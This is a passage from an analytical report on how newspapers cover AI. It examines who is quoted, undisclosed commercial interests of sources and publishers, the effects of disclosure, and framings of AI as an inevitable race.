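Costs were more prominent in 38 per cent of *The New York Times*'s maker-only articles, but in only 7 per cent of *The Wall Street Journal*'s. The *Times* figure is based on at most 26 articles, because costs were more prominent in only 11 maker-only articles across all three papers. Still, the difference is large, and it fits the *Journal*'s role as a paper for investors, who want to know which products might succeed. A rule requiring an outside source in every story would probably change the *Journal* more than the *Times*,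 where some reporters already supplied the criticism themselves.

Reporters look less critical in the larger European and American sample. Some of the interpretations that Zai and colleagues coded were for or against AI, while others, such as those about ethics or regulation, had no fixed side. The totals below include only the interpretations that took a side.

| Speaker | Statements taking a side | Favourable to AI |
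|---|---|---|
| Business | 672 | 85% |
| Journalists | 2,959 | 78% |
| Scientists | 505 | 77% |
| Politicians | 151 | 75% |
| Civil society | 364 | 61% |

Business speakers were the most favourable, but journalists writing in their own voice were only seven percentage points behind, and there were so many of them that they determined the overall balance. Across all speakers, including a few from the courts and the armed forces, 77 per cent of these statements favoured AI. Without the statements by business speakers, the figure would have been 76 per cent.

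This is the best evidence in these studies against the idea that newspapers would become much more critical if they quoted fewer executives. But it has an important weakness, because coders can only credit a statement to the person who appears to make it. When a reporter prints a company's claim without attribution, as in the Bakpax feature, coders count it as the journalist's. Some of the journalists' 2,304 favourable statements probably began this way, so deleting the quotes would leave much of the industry's influence in place. To find out how much, researchers would have to compare the articles with the press releases behind them, as Lewis and colleagues did for British news in 2006.

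There is also some evidence that sources do change the story. Vicsek and colleagues found few articles with hype, and in those the grand language was usually confined to one or two sentences connected with people who had a stake in the product. The rest of the article was more sober, so the hype apparently came from the sources. Articles that cited only people with a stake were also almost four times as likely to predict a brighter future as articles that cited only people without one. The objection about subject matter applies to this comparison too, since a launch is a natural occasion for talking about the future. But subject matter alone doesn't so easily explain why the grand language was concentrated around those sources.

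Quoting university researchers does not easily solve this problem. In the American sample, benefits were the dominant frame in 43 per cent of articles citing experts from outside companies, not much below the 51 per cent for articles citing company staff. Many articles cited both, so the two figures overlap. Vicsek and colleagues add that researchers and engineers often described systems they were developing themselves, and that someone hoping to attract funding has a reason to sound positive. In the other sample, among statements that presented AI as a saviour or a catastrophe, 82 per cent of scientists' were positive, compared with 73 per cent of journalists'. A reporter who wants an independent opinion therefore has to ask what researchers are developing as well as where they work.

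### Sources can change the subject

Critics of the press also care about which subjects come up, and Zai and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how these vary by speaker. Calls for laws, regulation or public education made up 13 per cent of politicians' interpretations of AI, but less than 4 per cent of those from business speakers, scientists and journalists. The figure was 6 per cent for civil society, which here includes ordinary citizens, interest groups and experts who are not scientists.

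Who speaks therefore seems to matter more for whether regulation comes up than for whether AI is portrayed favorably. Politicians supplied only 222 of the 6,841 interpretations, and 29 of these were about public responsibility, so regulation would remain a minor subject even if politicians were quoted far more often. Here too, the direction of causation is uncertain, because reporters call politicians when a law is already under discussion, as Bennett's indexing hypothesis would predict. A newspaper could still break the pattern by asking a legislator about a product that no legislature has yet discussed.

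Attention to ethics depended less on the speaker, making up between 6 and 10 per cent of the interpretations from politicians, business, civil society, journalists and scientists. Zai and colleagues recommend that journalists consult more philosophers, social scientists and lawyers. That may well be good advice, but their data give little reason to expect that quoting more activists alone would produce much more discussion of ethics. Limits and unknowns made up 21 per cent of scientists' interpretations, compared with 14 per cent of those from business.

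The way a story presents outsiders can also weaken what they say. Barakat observed that *The New York Times* tended to call people from the industry "experts" without qualification, but called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert". People from universities and civil society usually appeared as sceptics. One article named the industry's experts individually but attributed a warning collectively to unnamed "civil society groups and academics". A count of people quoted would miss such a group, even though the article included its warning.

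The criticism of the naming pattern is fair, because readers can look up a named person and judge their record. The objection to "outside" is weaker, because the word may help readers who want to know whether an expert has a stake in a product, and they would probably trust an outside expert more. The problem is that the articles don't label the other experts "inside". Barakat gives examples of these habits but doesn't count them, so they may be less common than they sound. A codebook could easily include them by recording whether an article names each person, gives their employer and calls them an expert.

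### How to isolate the effect

A study of how sources affect coverage has to compare articles on the same subject. The easiest way is to use articles about one event. When a vendor releases a model, dozens of outlets cover it on the same day, some with an outside source and some without. Researchers could collect the articles on 50 such launches and compare them only within each launch, so that a story about a missed tumour is never compared with one about a new product. They could also compare articles by the same reporter, since some reporters are more sceptical than others. These comparisons couldn't rule out the possibility that a reporter calls an outsider only when a particular product looks doubtful.

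An experiment could test whether the choice of sources changes the story. An organisation that supplies journalists with expert comment could arrange to learn of product launches under embargo. For a randomly chosen half of the launches, it would send reporters the phone numbers of three specialists who have no stake in the product and have agreed to answer that afternoon. For the other half, it would send nothing. Because the choice is random, reporters' opinions of the product would not affect which of them could easily find an outsider.

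Imagine that 70 per cent of the articles in the first group cite an outsider, against 40 per cent in the second, and that benefits are more prominent in 50 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second. The telephone numbers have lowered the share of favourable articles by 12 percentage points. But they changed the sources in only 30 per cent of cases, so the effect on those articles is larger:

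(62 − 50) ÷ (70 − 40) = 0.40

Among articles that cited an outsider only because the reporter was sent phone numbers, the share with a dominant benefit frame would be 40 percentage points lower than without the numbers. This estimate assumes that sending the numbers affected the framing only by leading reporters to cite outsiders. It would be wrong if some reporters talked to a specialist, became more doubtful and didn't quote the conversation, because the tone would change while the recorded sources stayed the same. The simple difference of 12 points would still be a valid estimate of the effect of sending the numbers.

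Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 530 independent articles, and more in practice because articles about the same launch resemble one another. The organisation should still choose by launch rather than by reporter, because reporters reuse one another's quotes. A specialist's comment to one reporter could soon appear in articles by competitors who never received the number.

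The coders shouldn't know which launches came with telephone numbers. They should judge each article twice, once in full and once with all the quotes removed. If only the full version becomes more critical, the outsider has added a critical paragraph to an otherwise unchanged story. If the reporter's own sentences also become more critical, the conversation has affected how the reporter understands the product. In the X-ray story, the radiologist's caution would then move from the ninth paragraph to the first.

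## How often commercial interests go undisclosed

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI news leaves out the commercial interests of the people it quotes. The existing counts show only who has an interest. Vicsek and colleagues recorded whether an article cited an invested source, but not whether it mentioned the source's stake. The Reuters Institute counted how often the news mentioned academics with company ties, but didn't record how articles described them.

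To measure this properly, researchers would have to find out what each source owns or earns, then check whether the article mentioned it. They could build on the coding scheme and database that Vicsek and colleagues have published. Other researchers have completed both steps for medical news, and there are related counts for defence experts and social media research. Their rates can't be applied to AI news, because each field has its own rules about declaring interests. But these studies show how news coverage comes to omit interests, and how a study of AI news could go wrong.

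### Independent comment on medical research

*Conflicts of interest and expertise of independent commenters in news stories* (Wang, Grey and Bolland, 2017), published in the *Canadian Medical Association Journal*, is the study that AI researchers could most easily copy. It identified 591 news stories about clinical research published in seven leading medical journals in the first three months of 2013. Only 92 of the stories, about one in six, quoted independent commentators, with 104 comments in total. Commentators counted as independent if they had no part in the study, its sponsorship or the journal's editorial, and had not helped to develop or sell the treatment.

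Two of the researchers then investigated each commentator separately. They read the disclosure statements in up to 20 of the person's earlier papers and searched the internet for the person's name, institution and subject. For 33 of the 104 comments, they found that the commentator had a relevant financial interest. The news stories disclosed 11 of these interests, but only 2 explicitly. Readers had to infer the other 9, for example from the fact that a doctor commenting on robotic surgery also performed it.

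These results could support very different headlines.

| What one counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News stories with an independent commentator whose financial interest went unreported | At most 22 of 591 | Under 4% |
| Independent comments with an unreported financial interest | 22 of 104 | 21% |
| Financial interests that stories did not report | 22 of 33 | 67% |
| Financial interests that stories did not report explicitly | 31 of 33 | 94% |

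The 21 per cent figure is the relevant one for a reader who comes across an independent expert in a medical story. An editor who wants to know how well reporters handle conflicts of interest needs the 67 per cent figure, but it is based on only 33 cases. If these were a random sample, the true figure could be from about 50 to 80 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also defined financial interests broadly, including a surgeon's income from an operation and a writer's income from a book about preventing Alzheimer's disease. By that standard, most people who have written books on AI would have a conflict whenever a newspaper quoted them on the subject. Still, the researchers rated 25 of the 33 interests as strong. They had more trouble agreeing on whether a story had reported a financial interest than on anything else they coded, and anyone coding AI news may have the same difficulty.

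Commentators' opinions closely matched their interests. When a financial interest was in line with the study's findings, 13 of 14 comments were positive, compared with 3 of 18 when it was not. This doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because a surgeon who believes in robotic surgery is likely to take it up, earn money from it and praise it. The pattern was the same among commentators with a record of consistent advocacy, whether or not they also had a financial interest. When their advocacy matched the findings, 34 of 35 comments were positive, compared with 3 of 19 among the rest.

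The pattern matters more to readers than its cause. If almost everyone with a certain interest praises a finding, readers learn very little from one more such person's praise. The rare commentator who has the same interest but is not impressed deserves more attention.

Advocacy groups supplied 23 of the comments. Six of these came from groups that took money from a company with an interest in the research, and no story mentioned the money. A similar study of AI news should therefore check who funds charities and campaign groups, as well as who employs professors. Disclosure was no better in medical journals than in newspapers. Eight of the 21 editorials had an author with a financial interest, and only two of those eight declared it, although all the journals required disclosure.

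### Declarations that never reach the news

Reporters sometimes omit interests that scientists have already declared. In *Disclosure of study funding and author conflicts of interest in press releases*, Sumner, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) tracked statements about funding and conflicts of interest from journal articles to press releases and then to the news. They examined health research that leading British universities and medical and scientific journals had publicised, using 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories from 2011, and 254 press releases and 578 news stories from 2015.

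| Stage | 2011 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles that named a funder | 94% | 84% |
| Press releases that named a funder | 29% | 52% |
| News stories that named a funder | 9% | 10% |
| Press releases that mentioned a conflict the scientists had declared | 1 of 268 | 1 of 55 |
| News stories that mentioned a conflict the scientists had declared | 4 of 380 | 0 of 114 |

The researchers chose the two collections differently, so the table doesn't show a trend. It also doesn't show that 90 per cent of stories hid a commercial interest, because governments, charities and universities paid for most of the research, and leaving out a funder such as the Medical Research Council doesn't hide one. Among stories about research with industry funding, 38 of 226 (17 per cent) mentioned that funding in 2011, and none of 27 did in 2015.

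The last row of the table is more worrying. Scientists had declared a conflict of interest in the journal article, but only 4 of 494 stories mentioned it. Lack of time to investigate can't explain this, because the reporter only had to read the declaration, or the press officer to copy it.

Naming the funder in a press release seems to make news stories more likely to name it. In the 2011 collection, an estimated 22 per cent of stories named a funder when the press release did, compared with 7 per cent when it didn't. In 2015 the figures were 16 and 2 per cent. Sumner and colleagues believe that part of this difference is causal, since reporters write from press releases. But even if all of it were, putting the funder in every press release would still leave about four in five stories without it, so editors would also have to want the information.

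AI reporters often have less information about conflicts of interest. A product launch may come with no journal article. Many papers on language technology appear at conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body. The association did not require a conflict-of-interest statement when Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) wrote *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*. They point out that the same researchers must declare their interests when they publish in academic journals, and they propose adding a simple statement or checkbox to the submission process.

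### Retired officers and social media researchers

Action on Armed Violence, a British organisation, studied 33 former senior military figures who had taken jobs with defence, security, technology or intelligence companies. It found that 19 of them, or 58 per cent, had appeared in the British media at least once between 2015 and May 2026 without the outlet mentioning the connection, according to *Legacy media platforms ex-military figures without disclosing war industry links* (Glenton, 2026). Outlets introduced them by their former rank or command. The organisation called this a "systemic failure". One such appearance was enough to be counted, so the length of the period can make the rate sound more alarming.

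The omissions matter, because viewers tend to regard a retired general as a neutral public servant. But "at least once" in 11 years is a very demanding test. Suppose that each of the 33 had given ten interviews, and outlets forgot to mention the connection in a random 8 per cent of them. The chance that a given officer would have at least one such interview is:

1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57

Action on Armed Violence could therefore have found almost the same result if outlets had disclosed the connection 92 per cent of the time, or if they had never disclosed it for 19 officers and always disclosed it for the other 14. A study that counted AI professors in this way would have the same problem, and the most frequently quoted professors would be the most likely to be counted as cases of non-disclosure.

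Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, studied scientific papers rather than news, but three of the four companies they looked at, Google, Meta and Microsoft, also sell AI; the fourth was X. They took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for each author's recent employment by one of the companies, funding from one, or papers written with one of their employees. In 49 per cent of the papers, at least one author had such a tie within the period the journal's rules covered. Only 20 per cent of the papers gave any sign of a tie.

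The difference, 29 per cent of all papers, is the basis for UC Irvine's headline, *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). By the same figures, about 59 per cent of the papers with ties did not disclose them. Neither percentage measures undisclosed payments, because the most common tie was a past collaboration, which may have involved no money. A paper was counted if even one author had a tie, and only 21 per cent of the authors did.

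Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties in 42 per cent of the 227 papers that explicitly declared no competing interests. Papers with ties also received roughly twice as much attention as the others, including in the news, though this may be because famous scientists attract both company partners and reporters. Journalists who rely on a paper's declaration will therefore miss many ties, especially since the papers they cover are more likely to have them.

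### What an AI expert may own or earn

An executive's salary is easy to identify, but an academic can have several less visible interests. A company may pay them consulting fees or give their laboratory grants or computing credits (vouchers for time on the company's computers). Credits matter in AI because training large models is too expensive for most universities. Academics may also own shares in a vendor or have founded a start-up. Reporters can check some of these interests much more easily than others.

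| Interest | Where a reporter can look | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Staff pages, CVs, affiliations on recent papers | Part-time work that produces no papers |
| Shares and options | Stock market filings, which cover top executives and very large shareholders | Most other holdings, especially in private companies |
| Consulting | CVs, disclosure statements in journals | The clients' names and the fees |
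| Grants | Funding statements, companies' lists of award winners | Unrestricted gifts |
| Computing credits | Acknowledgements in papers | What the credits were worth |
| A start-up | Company registers, patents, the start-up's website | The size of the founder's share |

There is no standard place to look for academics' disclosures of industry funding. Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update* reports that academics had disclosed Google funding in CVs, footnotes and personal blogs. Industry payments to doctors in the United States are easier to check, because a law requires at least some of them to be made public. No comparable register exists for computer scientists.

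If a reporter searches for a professor's company funding and finds none, that is only weak evidence that the professor has had none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues tested this with the academic editors who had handled the social media papers. They compared the editors' CVs with funding statements and companies' public lists of awards. Only 14 per cent of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in those public sources. Suppose that 30 of 100 professors have each had one year of company funding and that a search has the same 14 per cent chance of finding it. The search would identify about 4 of them. About 26 of the other 96 would also have had funding, so finding nothing lowers the reporter's estimate that a professor has had funding only from 30 to 27 per cent.

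*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) looked for financial ties to large technology companies among 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. It found that 125 had had such ties at some time and 23 had not. Whether the other 119 had any was unknown, so the true share could be anywhere between 47 and 91 per cent.

Searches for undisclosed ties can also overcount them. In February 2024 Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, invited 22 academics to discuss AI, saying he wanted to bring "some objectivity" to the subject. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that 15 of them had ties to large technology companies that Khanna had not disclosed. The list includes Fei-Fei Li, a former chief scientist at Google Cloud. It also includes Andrew Selbst, because he was once a researcher at an institute Microsoft helped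 found, and Sarah Myers West, whose institute had stopped taking the companies' money and begun criticizing them.

Based on the details given, only eight of the 15 had worked for or advised one of the companies, or had received money for their own projects from a company or from the fund of one of its present or former leaders. Counting only these eight reduces the share from 68 to 36 per cent. One of the others, Kristian Lum, announced a job at Google DeepMind days after the meeting, so a search of earlier jobs and grants would not have revealed it.

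The size and purpose of a payment matter too. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor on the list, had received $690,000 from Microsoft for research on AI decision-making. She replied that it was an unrestricted gift with no obligations, and that academics should use industry resources for research that benefits the public. She would still have a conflict of interest when commenting on Microsoft, because the standard definition concerns the risk of influence, not the terms of the gift. But readers would judge such a gift differently from a fee for promoting a product, so journalists should specify the kind of payment.

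Peters and colleagues interviewed six experienced medical and science journalists, who estimated that checking an expert's interests takes one to two hours. None of them followed a fixed procedure once they found a commercial interest. A freelancer who earns 200 dollars for a column, as one in Canada did, can't spend six hours checking three people. It is much quicker to ask each source directly whether anyone affected by the story pays them, has funded their laboratory or has given them shares. Sources can lie, but a direct question makes it harder for them to claim later that they forgot.

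### One professor, three descriptions

Suppose the company selling the X-ray program pays a computer science professor to advise it one day a week and has given her share options. A reporter asks her whether hospitals should buy such programs now or wait for independent trials, and she recommends buying. The reporter could describe her in any of these ways without writing anything false.

| Description | What readers learn | How Wang and colleagues' rules would probably classify it |
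|---|---|---|
| "A professor of computer science" | She has relevant expertise | Unreported |
| "A professor of computer science who works with companies on X-ray software" | She has some connection with the industry | Reported implicitly |
| "A professor of computer science who is a paid adviser to the company and has options on its shares" | She may gain if hospitals take her advice | Reported explicitly |

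The last description is only about 15 words longer than the first. It gives readers a reason to seek a second opinion before accepting her advice. If the article called her just "a company adviser", it would also mislead readers by hiding her expertise.

The existing counts of AI sources would treat all three descriptions alike, so a newspaper that always used the first would score the same as one that always used the last.

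How much to disclose depends on the subject. If a source holds stock options in a company, they are just as relevant when she criticises a rival's program as when she praises the company's own, because the company may gain either way. They are probably irrelevant if she is explaining how students cheat with chatbots. Listing them in that case would take up space and might teach readers to ignore such notes.

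### Newspapers that do business with AI companies

News organisations have their own commercial interests in AI, as many publishers now sell AI companies access to articles for training models and answering users' questions. *The OpenAI-American Media Merger Is Now Complete* (Romero, 2025) lists OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press in July 2023, Axel Springer in December 2023, the *Financial Times* in April 2024, and News Corp and Vox Media in May 2024. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list kept by the public relations trade site Everything-PR, included more than 40 deals with AI companies by late November 2026. The largest was News Corp's, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In most cases, at least one side has not confirmed the terms.

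News Corp owns *The Wall Street Journal*, which had the most favourable AI coverage of the three newspapers in Vicsek and colleagues' sample. News Corp's AI deal can't explain that, because the sample ended in June 2022, almost two years before the deal. *The New York Times*, USA Today Co. and CNN also have an interest, because they are suing AI companies and would benefit if the public came to think that those companies had taken their work unfairly. The *Times* had already sued OpenAI when Barakat counted its sources in early 2024, yet most of the people it quoted still came from the commercial technology industry.

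Tools, as well as money, may tie a publisher to an AI vendor. According to OpenAI, *Le Monde* has built its translation style guide into ChatGPT models to speed up its English edition, and the Spanish group PRISA Media uses OpenAI's technology in several editorial tools. An editor who relies on such tools might be reluctant to lose them. There is no evidence that this has changed anybody's coverage, but readers of a story about OpenAI would reasonably want to know that the publisher uses its tools. Columbia Journalism Review raises a related concern, that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it decides which publishers are "high-quality" enough to be partners. A newspaper that hopes to be chosen has an interest even before it signs a contract.

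There seems to be no published count of how often stories about AI companies mention these deals. Some stories do mention a deal or a lawsuit, but individual examples don't show how common this is. Researchers could count fairly easily by collecting every article in a partner's newspapers that is mainly about OpenAI, starting on the day of the deal, and searching each one for a mention of the deal. They should also check articles about Anthropic and Google, because a publisher that earns money from OpenAI has an interest in how OpenAI's rivals are doing.

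A newspaper has less excuse for omitting its own interests than for missing a professor's, since it knows what contracts it has signed. Nonprofit newsrooms offer a model. *Designing Transparency Cues in Online News Platforms to Promote Trust* (2021) notes that several organisations list their donors on their websites, but only a handful, such as the *Texas Tribune*, tell readers when a donor appears in a story. Telling readers in the story is much more useful, because few people who read an article about OpenAI will go looking for a page about the publisher's finances. Tani reported that NBC News added a note about the Tarbell Center's funding to its OpenAI story only after OpenAI complained. Publishing software could add such notes automatically.

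### Ownership, payment and suspicion

Some media businesses have closer ties to the AI industry than a licensing deal. OpenAI bought the technology talk show TBPN in April 2026 and promised that it would remain editorially independent. The ownership is public, but viewers who see a short clip on social media may not know about it. It is also hard to judge how independent the show will be. The promise can protect the hosts' choice of guests and questions, but an owner still controls the budget and can replace the people in charge. Hosts also have less protection if they answer to an executive responsible for the company's reputation than if they answer to an independent board.

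Build American AI, a group that campaigns for the industry, has paid influencers. Such a payment is more direct than a licensing fee because the sponsor is buying the message rather than access to an archive. It is also easy to miss, since followers expect an influencer's opinions to be personal. A label such as "paid partnership" would tell them that someone had paid, but they couldn't tell who stood to gain unless they also knew who funded the group.

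The case of The Wire by Acutus, a site that publishes machine-written news, is less clear because its suspected links to AI interests are disputed. Circumstantial evidence needs more careful interpretation than a contract or a published acquisition. Shared staff or a shared address would suggest that two organisations deal with each other, and a series of favourable articles would be consistent with sponsorship. Neither would show that anyone had paid for the articles, as an invoice or an admission would.

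A site's failure to tell readers that AI wrote its articles doesn't show that it has a hidden sponsor. The audit *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) classified about 9 per cent of recent articles in American newspapers as partly or wholly AI-generated. The rate was particularly high at smaller local papers, which have an obvious reason to save money.

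Critics of the AI industry and critics of AI safety groups both sometimes treat suspected links as payments. A count of undisclosed interests should report ownership, payments and suspected links separately. Otherwise a researcher who once worked at an institute with a Microsoft grant would count the same as an influencer with a contract.

### What readers do with a disclosure

Readers may not discount an interested source's claims by about the right amount, as the argument for disclosure assumes they will. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) cites experiments on advice by Cain and colleagues, who found that people do not discount a biased expert's claims enough after learning about a conflict of interest, and that disclosure can sometimes increase their trust. Admitting to an interest may make an expert seem honest.

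In one of Cain and colleagues' experiments, people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were high. When these advisers had to reveal this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration.

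An invented example shows how this could leave a newspaper reader worse off. The X-ray program finds 80 of every 100 tumours. Without disclosure, the professor tells a reporter that it finds 85, and the reader believes her. If she discloses her share options, she feels freer to promote the program and claims 95. The reader subtracts 5 because of the options and arrives at 90, which is further from the true figure than 85.

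News differs from the experiment in ways that could help readers. A professor who speaks to a reporter may not know how the article will describe her, so she may have no reason to exaggerate more. The reporter can check her figure against a published test or quote someone who disputes it. Newspaper readers also seldom have to act on one person's advice. The coin experiment is good evidence that disclosure can fail, but weak evidence of how often it fails in the news.

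A direct test would give randomly chosen readers the same article with one of the three descriptions of the professor. It would need to measure more than whether they trust her less, because readers who stop believing an accurate claim are worse informed. The professor should therefore give the correct figure in one version of the article and an inflated figure in another. Disclosure works if it reduces belief in the inflated figure more than in the correct one. This would be hard to achieve with a line about share options, because the line is the same in both versions. Readers would probably judge the figure better if the article also included the result of an independent trial.

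Some of the journalists whom Peters and colleagues interviewed worried that readers would take even a trivial payment as proof of bias, and thought that experts who disclose their interests may face more scrutiny than those who don't. A newsroom can reduce this unfairness by asking every source the same questions and printing only the interests that bear on the story, with the amount if it is known.

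Disclosure may also influence which experts reporters use, regardless of how readers respond. Several of the same journalists avoid quoting experts with extensive conflicts, or use them only for background. A reporter who has to write that a professor is a paid adviser with share options may decide to call someone else instead, or as well.

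## Whether news presents AI as inevitable, and what that rules out

If an article discloses that a professor holds share options in the X-ray company, readers can discount her advice to buy its program. The disclosure helps them much less if the article also says that every hospital will soon use such programs anyway. Critics of the press say that reporters often present AI as inevitable in this way. Research partly supports them, but the coverage it describes is milder than a flat claim that nobody can stop AI, and nobody seems to have established how common such coverage is.

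### Unavoidable but undecided

João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen have studied the question most directly, analysing coverage of AI from June 2020 to September 2023 in *The New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil. According to the University of Manchester's summary, they found fascination with systems such as ChatGPT, but also considerable tension and uncertainty about where AI was heading. They concluded that the papers had done more than amplify hype. The coverage repeatedly presented an open-ended inevitability, a softer kind that leaves AI's course uncertain.

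Magalhães and Smit call this coverage a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle for power over AI and the journalists who report on the struggle become actors in it. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons or climate change was a common theme in all three papers. A reader could take that comparison as a reason for despair or, since governments have negotiated treaties on both, as a reason to negotiate one on AI.

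The future can be uncertain without being something people can choose, as with next month's weather. But a story about a power struggle implies that somebody's decisions matter, so this coverage left more room for politics than a story about a product launch would. It raised the question of who would control AI, but not whether to have it. Magalhães concedes that technology companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, but he still thinks newspapers should have given more space to people who have long called for "radical resistance".

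His view that journalists served these companies by presenting AI as inevitable is an interpretation. A vendor gains if readers never think of refusing its product, but it may lose if they keep reading about governments that want to control that product. Magalhães and Smit identified a recurring pattern in three prestigious newspapers, but their finding doesn't show what share of articles follow it. The debate has also widened since 2023, as the coverage of Bernie Sanders's proposed pause shows.

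Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin (2025), in *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism*, cite a similar finding from a German study, in which even detailed stories about local uses of AI reinforced the idea that it was inevitable. They argue that journalists sustain hype less by praising AI than by repeatedly failing to question it. This criticism is hard to answer, because a reporter who writes about a bakery that plans its orders with AI has claimed nothing about the future, and she can't ask in every such story whether society should have AI. Many such stories together might still leave readers thinking that the matter is closed, but it would be unfair to blame any one of them.

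### AI as a race

Reporters can also make AI seem unavoidable by describing it as a race. In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology counted how often this happened in 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. Their "competition" frame covers any description of AI as a contest between countries or companies. They compared it with three others: killer robots, a world without work, and an economic gold rush.

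The sources in their collection include PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. The last two columns of the table show the combined figures for these three services.

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012 to 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | From press-release services | Share from press-release services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% | 509 | 30% |
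| World without work | 688 | 0.5% | 78 | 11% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 0.6% | 301 | 45% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 0.2% | 36 | 8% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, but all four were rare. Of 125,567 articles that mentioned AI, only 3,207 used any of them, and many of the rest were financial reporting. The press-release figures are consistent with companies preferring to talk about competition and wealth more than weapons and unemployment. *The New York Times* used the killer robots frame 121 times, the competition frame 105 times and the gold rush frame 7 times.

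The search was crude, however. It looked for "AI" within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "arms race", so it would miss a long article about China overtaking America that didn't use such a phrase. It would also catch articles that criticised the idea of a race. One example from Imbrie and colleagues, a CBS News article, is about tensions that were "stoking the narrative" of an AI arms race. A press release about a firm's lead over its competitors counts too, even though it isn't about geopolitics. The counts are useful as history, but they can't show how common the frame is in 2026.

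Governments have also talked about AI as a race. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, compared 14 strategy papers, speeches and similar documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The four governments gave much the same account. They said that a technological revolution was under way and would change everything, and that their country had to keep up with others already pursuing it or lose its prosperity and security. Germany warned in its high-tech strategy that "the fast beat the slow". The governments also said that nobody knew exactly how the revolution would turn out, so the country needed strong leaders to steer it.

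Bareis and Katzenbach notice an inconsistency in this story. If AI is a force of history that sweeps over societies, leaders can do little to steer it, yet the four governments planned to steer it in different directions. France wanted AI for medicine and zero-emission transport, and Germany wanted it for manufacturing. The Trump administration promised to remove barriers for industry, while China's government planned to use AI to monitor the public and maintain social stability. The governments backed these plans with money and rules, acting as if policy could change what AI was for despite what they said about inevitability.

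Some of the quotations are weaker evidence than Bareis and Katzenbach suggest. The Chinese government's statement that AI "will profoundly change human society" is a forecast of a large effect and doesn't deny that people have a choice. Emmanuel Macron, whom they quote as an example of inevitability, told his audience that "we have to choose". Governments are also unlikely to argue against AI in a national AI strategy. But the documents do show that governments as well as vendors use the language of necessity. Under Bennett's indexing hypothesis, reporters who follow officials would pick it up from them even without company press releases.

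### How talk of necessity closes a discussion

The best account of how such language works is *Technological determinism and discursive closure in organizational mergers* (Leonardi and Jackson, 2004). The paper examines what executives told the public when Qwest, a five-year-old internet company, took over the telephone company US West, and when AOL took over Time Warner. Leonardi and Jackson collected nearly 250 newspaper articles from 1998 to 2002, along with speeches and press releases.

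Both mergers were controversial, and the executives answered the ordinary business question of whether the companies should merge by talking about the internet. They said that it was changing the world, that its course was certain and that its arrival was progress, so a company could only join in or fall behind. A Qwest trustee said of fibre optics that "we can't do anything to change it". AOL and Time Warner made an argument that Leonardi and Jackson call curious. They claimed that televisions, telephones and computers would merge whatever anyone did, but also that this required the two companies to merge.

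Leonardi and Jackson borrow the term "discursive closure" from the communication scholar Stanley Deetz. It means suppressing a conflict through the way people talk about it, often without anyone noticing. Deetz listed six ways this happens. The last column of the table applies them to the invented company that sells the X-ray program.

| Mechanism | In the mergers | In a story about the X-ray program |
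|---|---|---|
| Disqualification: only some people may speak with authority | Senior executives spoke for the companies, and ordinary employees didn't | The reporter quotes the company and a minister but no hospital staff |
| Naturalisation: human decisions look like nature | Executives talked about "the internet" as one thing that evolved by itself | "AI is moving into radiology", when hospital managers are buying it |
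| Neutralisation: values disappear from view | If devices were bound to converge, nobody needed to discuss consumer choice | An accuracy figure replaces the question of how many missed tumours are acceptable |
| Topical avoidance: some subjects never come up | Qwest didn't mention US West's notoriously poor service | Nobody asks who pays for a missed tumour |
| Legitimation: a plan borrows a grand value | The merger stood for innovation and the "new economy" | Buying the program stands for medical progress |
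| Pacification: people discuss an objection but turn to what nobody can change | Asked about competition, executives talked about the course of technology | Asked about radiologists' jobs, the company says the whole world of work is changing |

Pacification is probably the most relevant to AI news, because it doesn't look like evasion. The executive takes the question about jobs seriously and may give a long, thoughtful reply. But the reply moves the conversation from something the listener can decide, such as whether her hospital keeps its radiologists, to something she can't, such as what happens to the whole world of work. Leonardi (2008) later argued in *Indeterminacy and the Discourse of Inevitability in International Technology Management* that such talk makes the relationship between technology and culture look settled when it isn't.

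The study of the mergers can't show how well claims of inevitability work. Leonardi and Jackson included an article only if it contained statements by an official or an industry analyst, so their collection contains many corporate statements. Opponents still appeared in the newspapers, including one critic who compared the AOL merger with control of the railways a century earlier. Both mergers went ahead, but they might have done so even if the executives had not presented them as inevitable.

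While the companies were defending the AOL merger, the head of AOL's television service predicted that televisions would contain computers and connect to the web, and that music and telephone calls would arrive over the internet. All of this came true, but other companies built most of it, and Time Warner got rid of AOL in 2009. The accurate forecast about technology gave no support to the merger.

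### Three claims in one sentence

"AI is coming, whether we like it or not" can mean at least three things. It can mean that AI will become more capable, or that people will adopt it everywhere. It can also mean that policy cannot change how fast this happens, what AI is used for, or who gains and loses. Journalists and their sources often move between these claims without noticing, although the claims require very different evidence.

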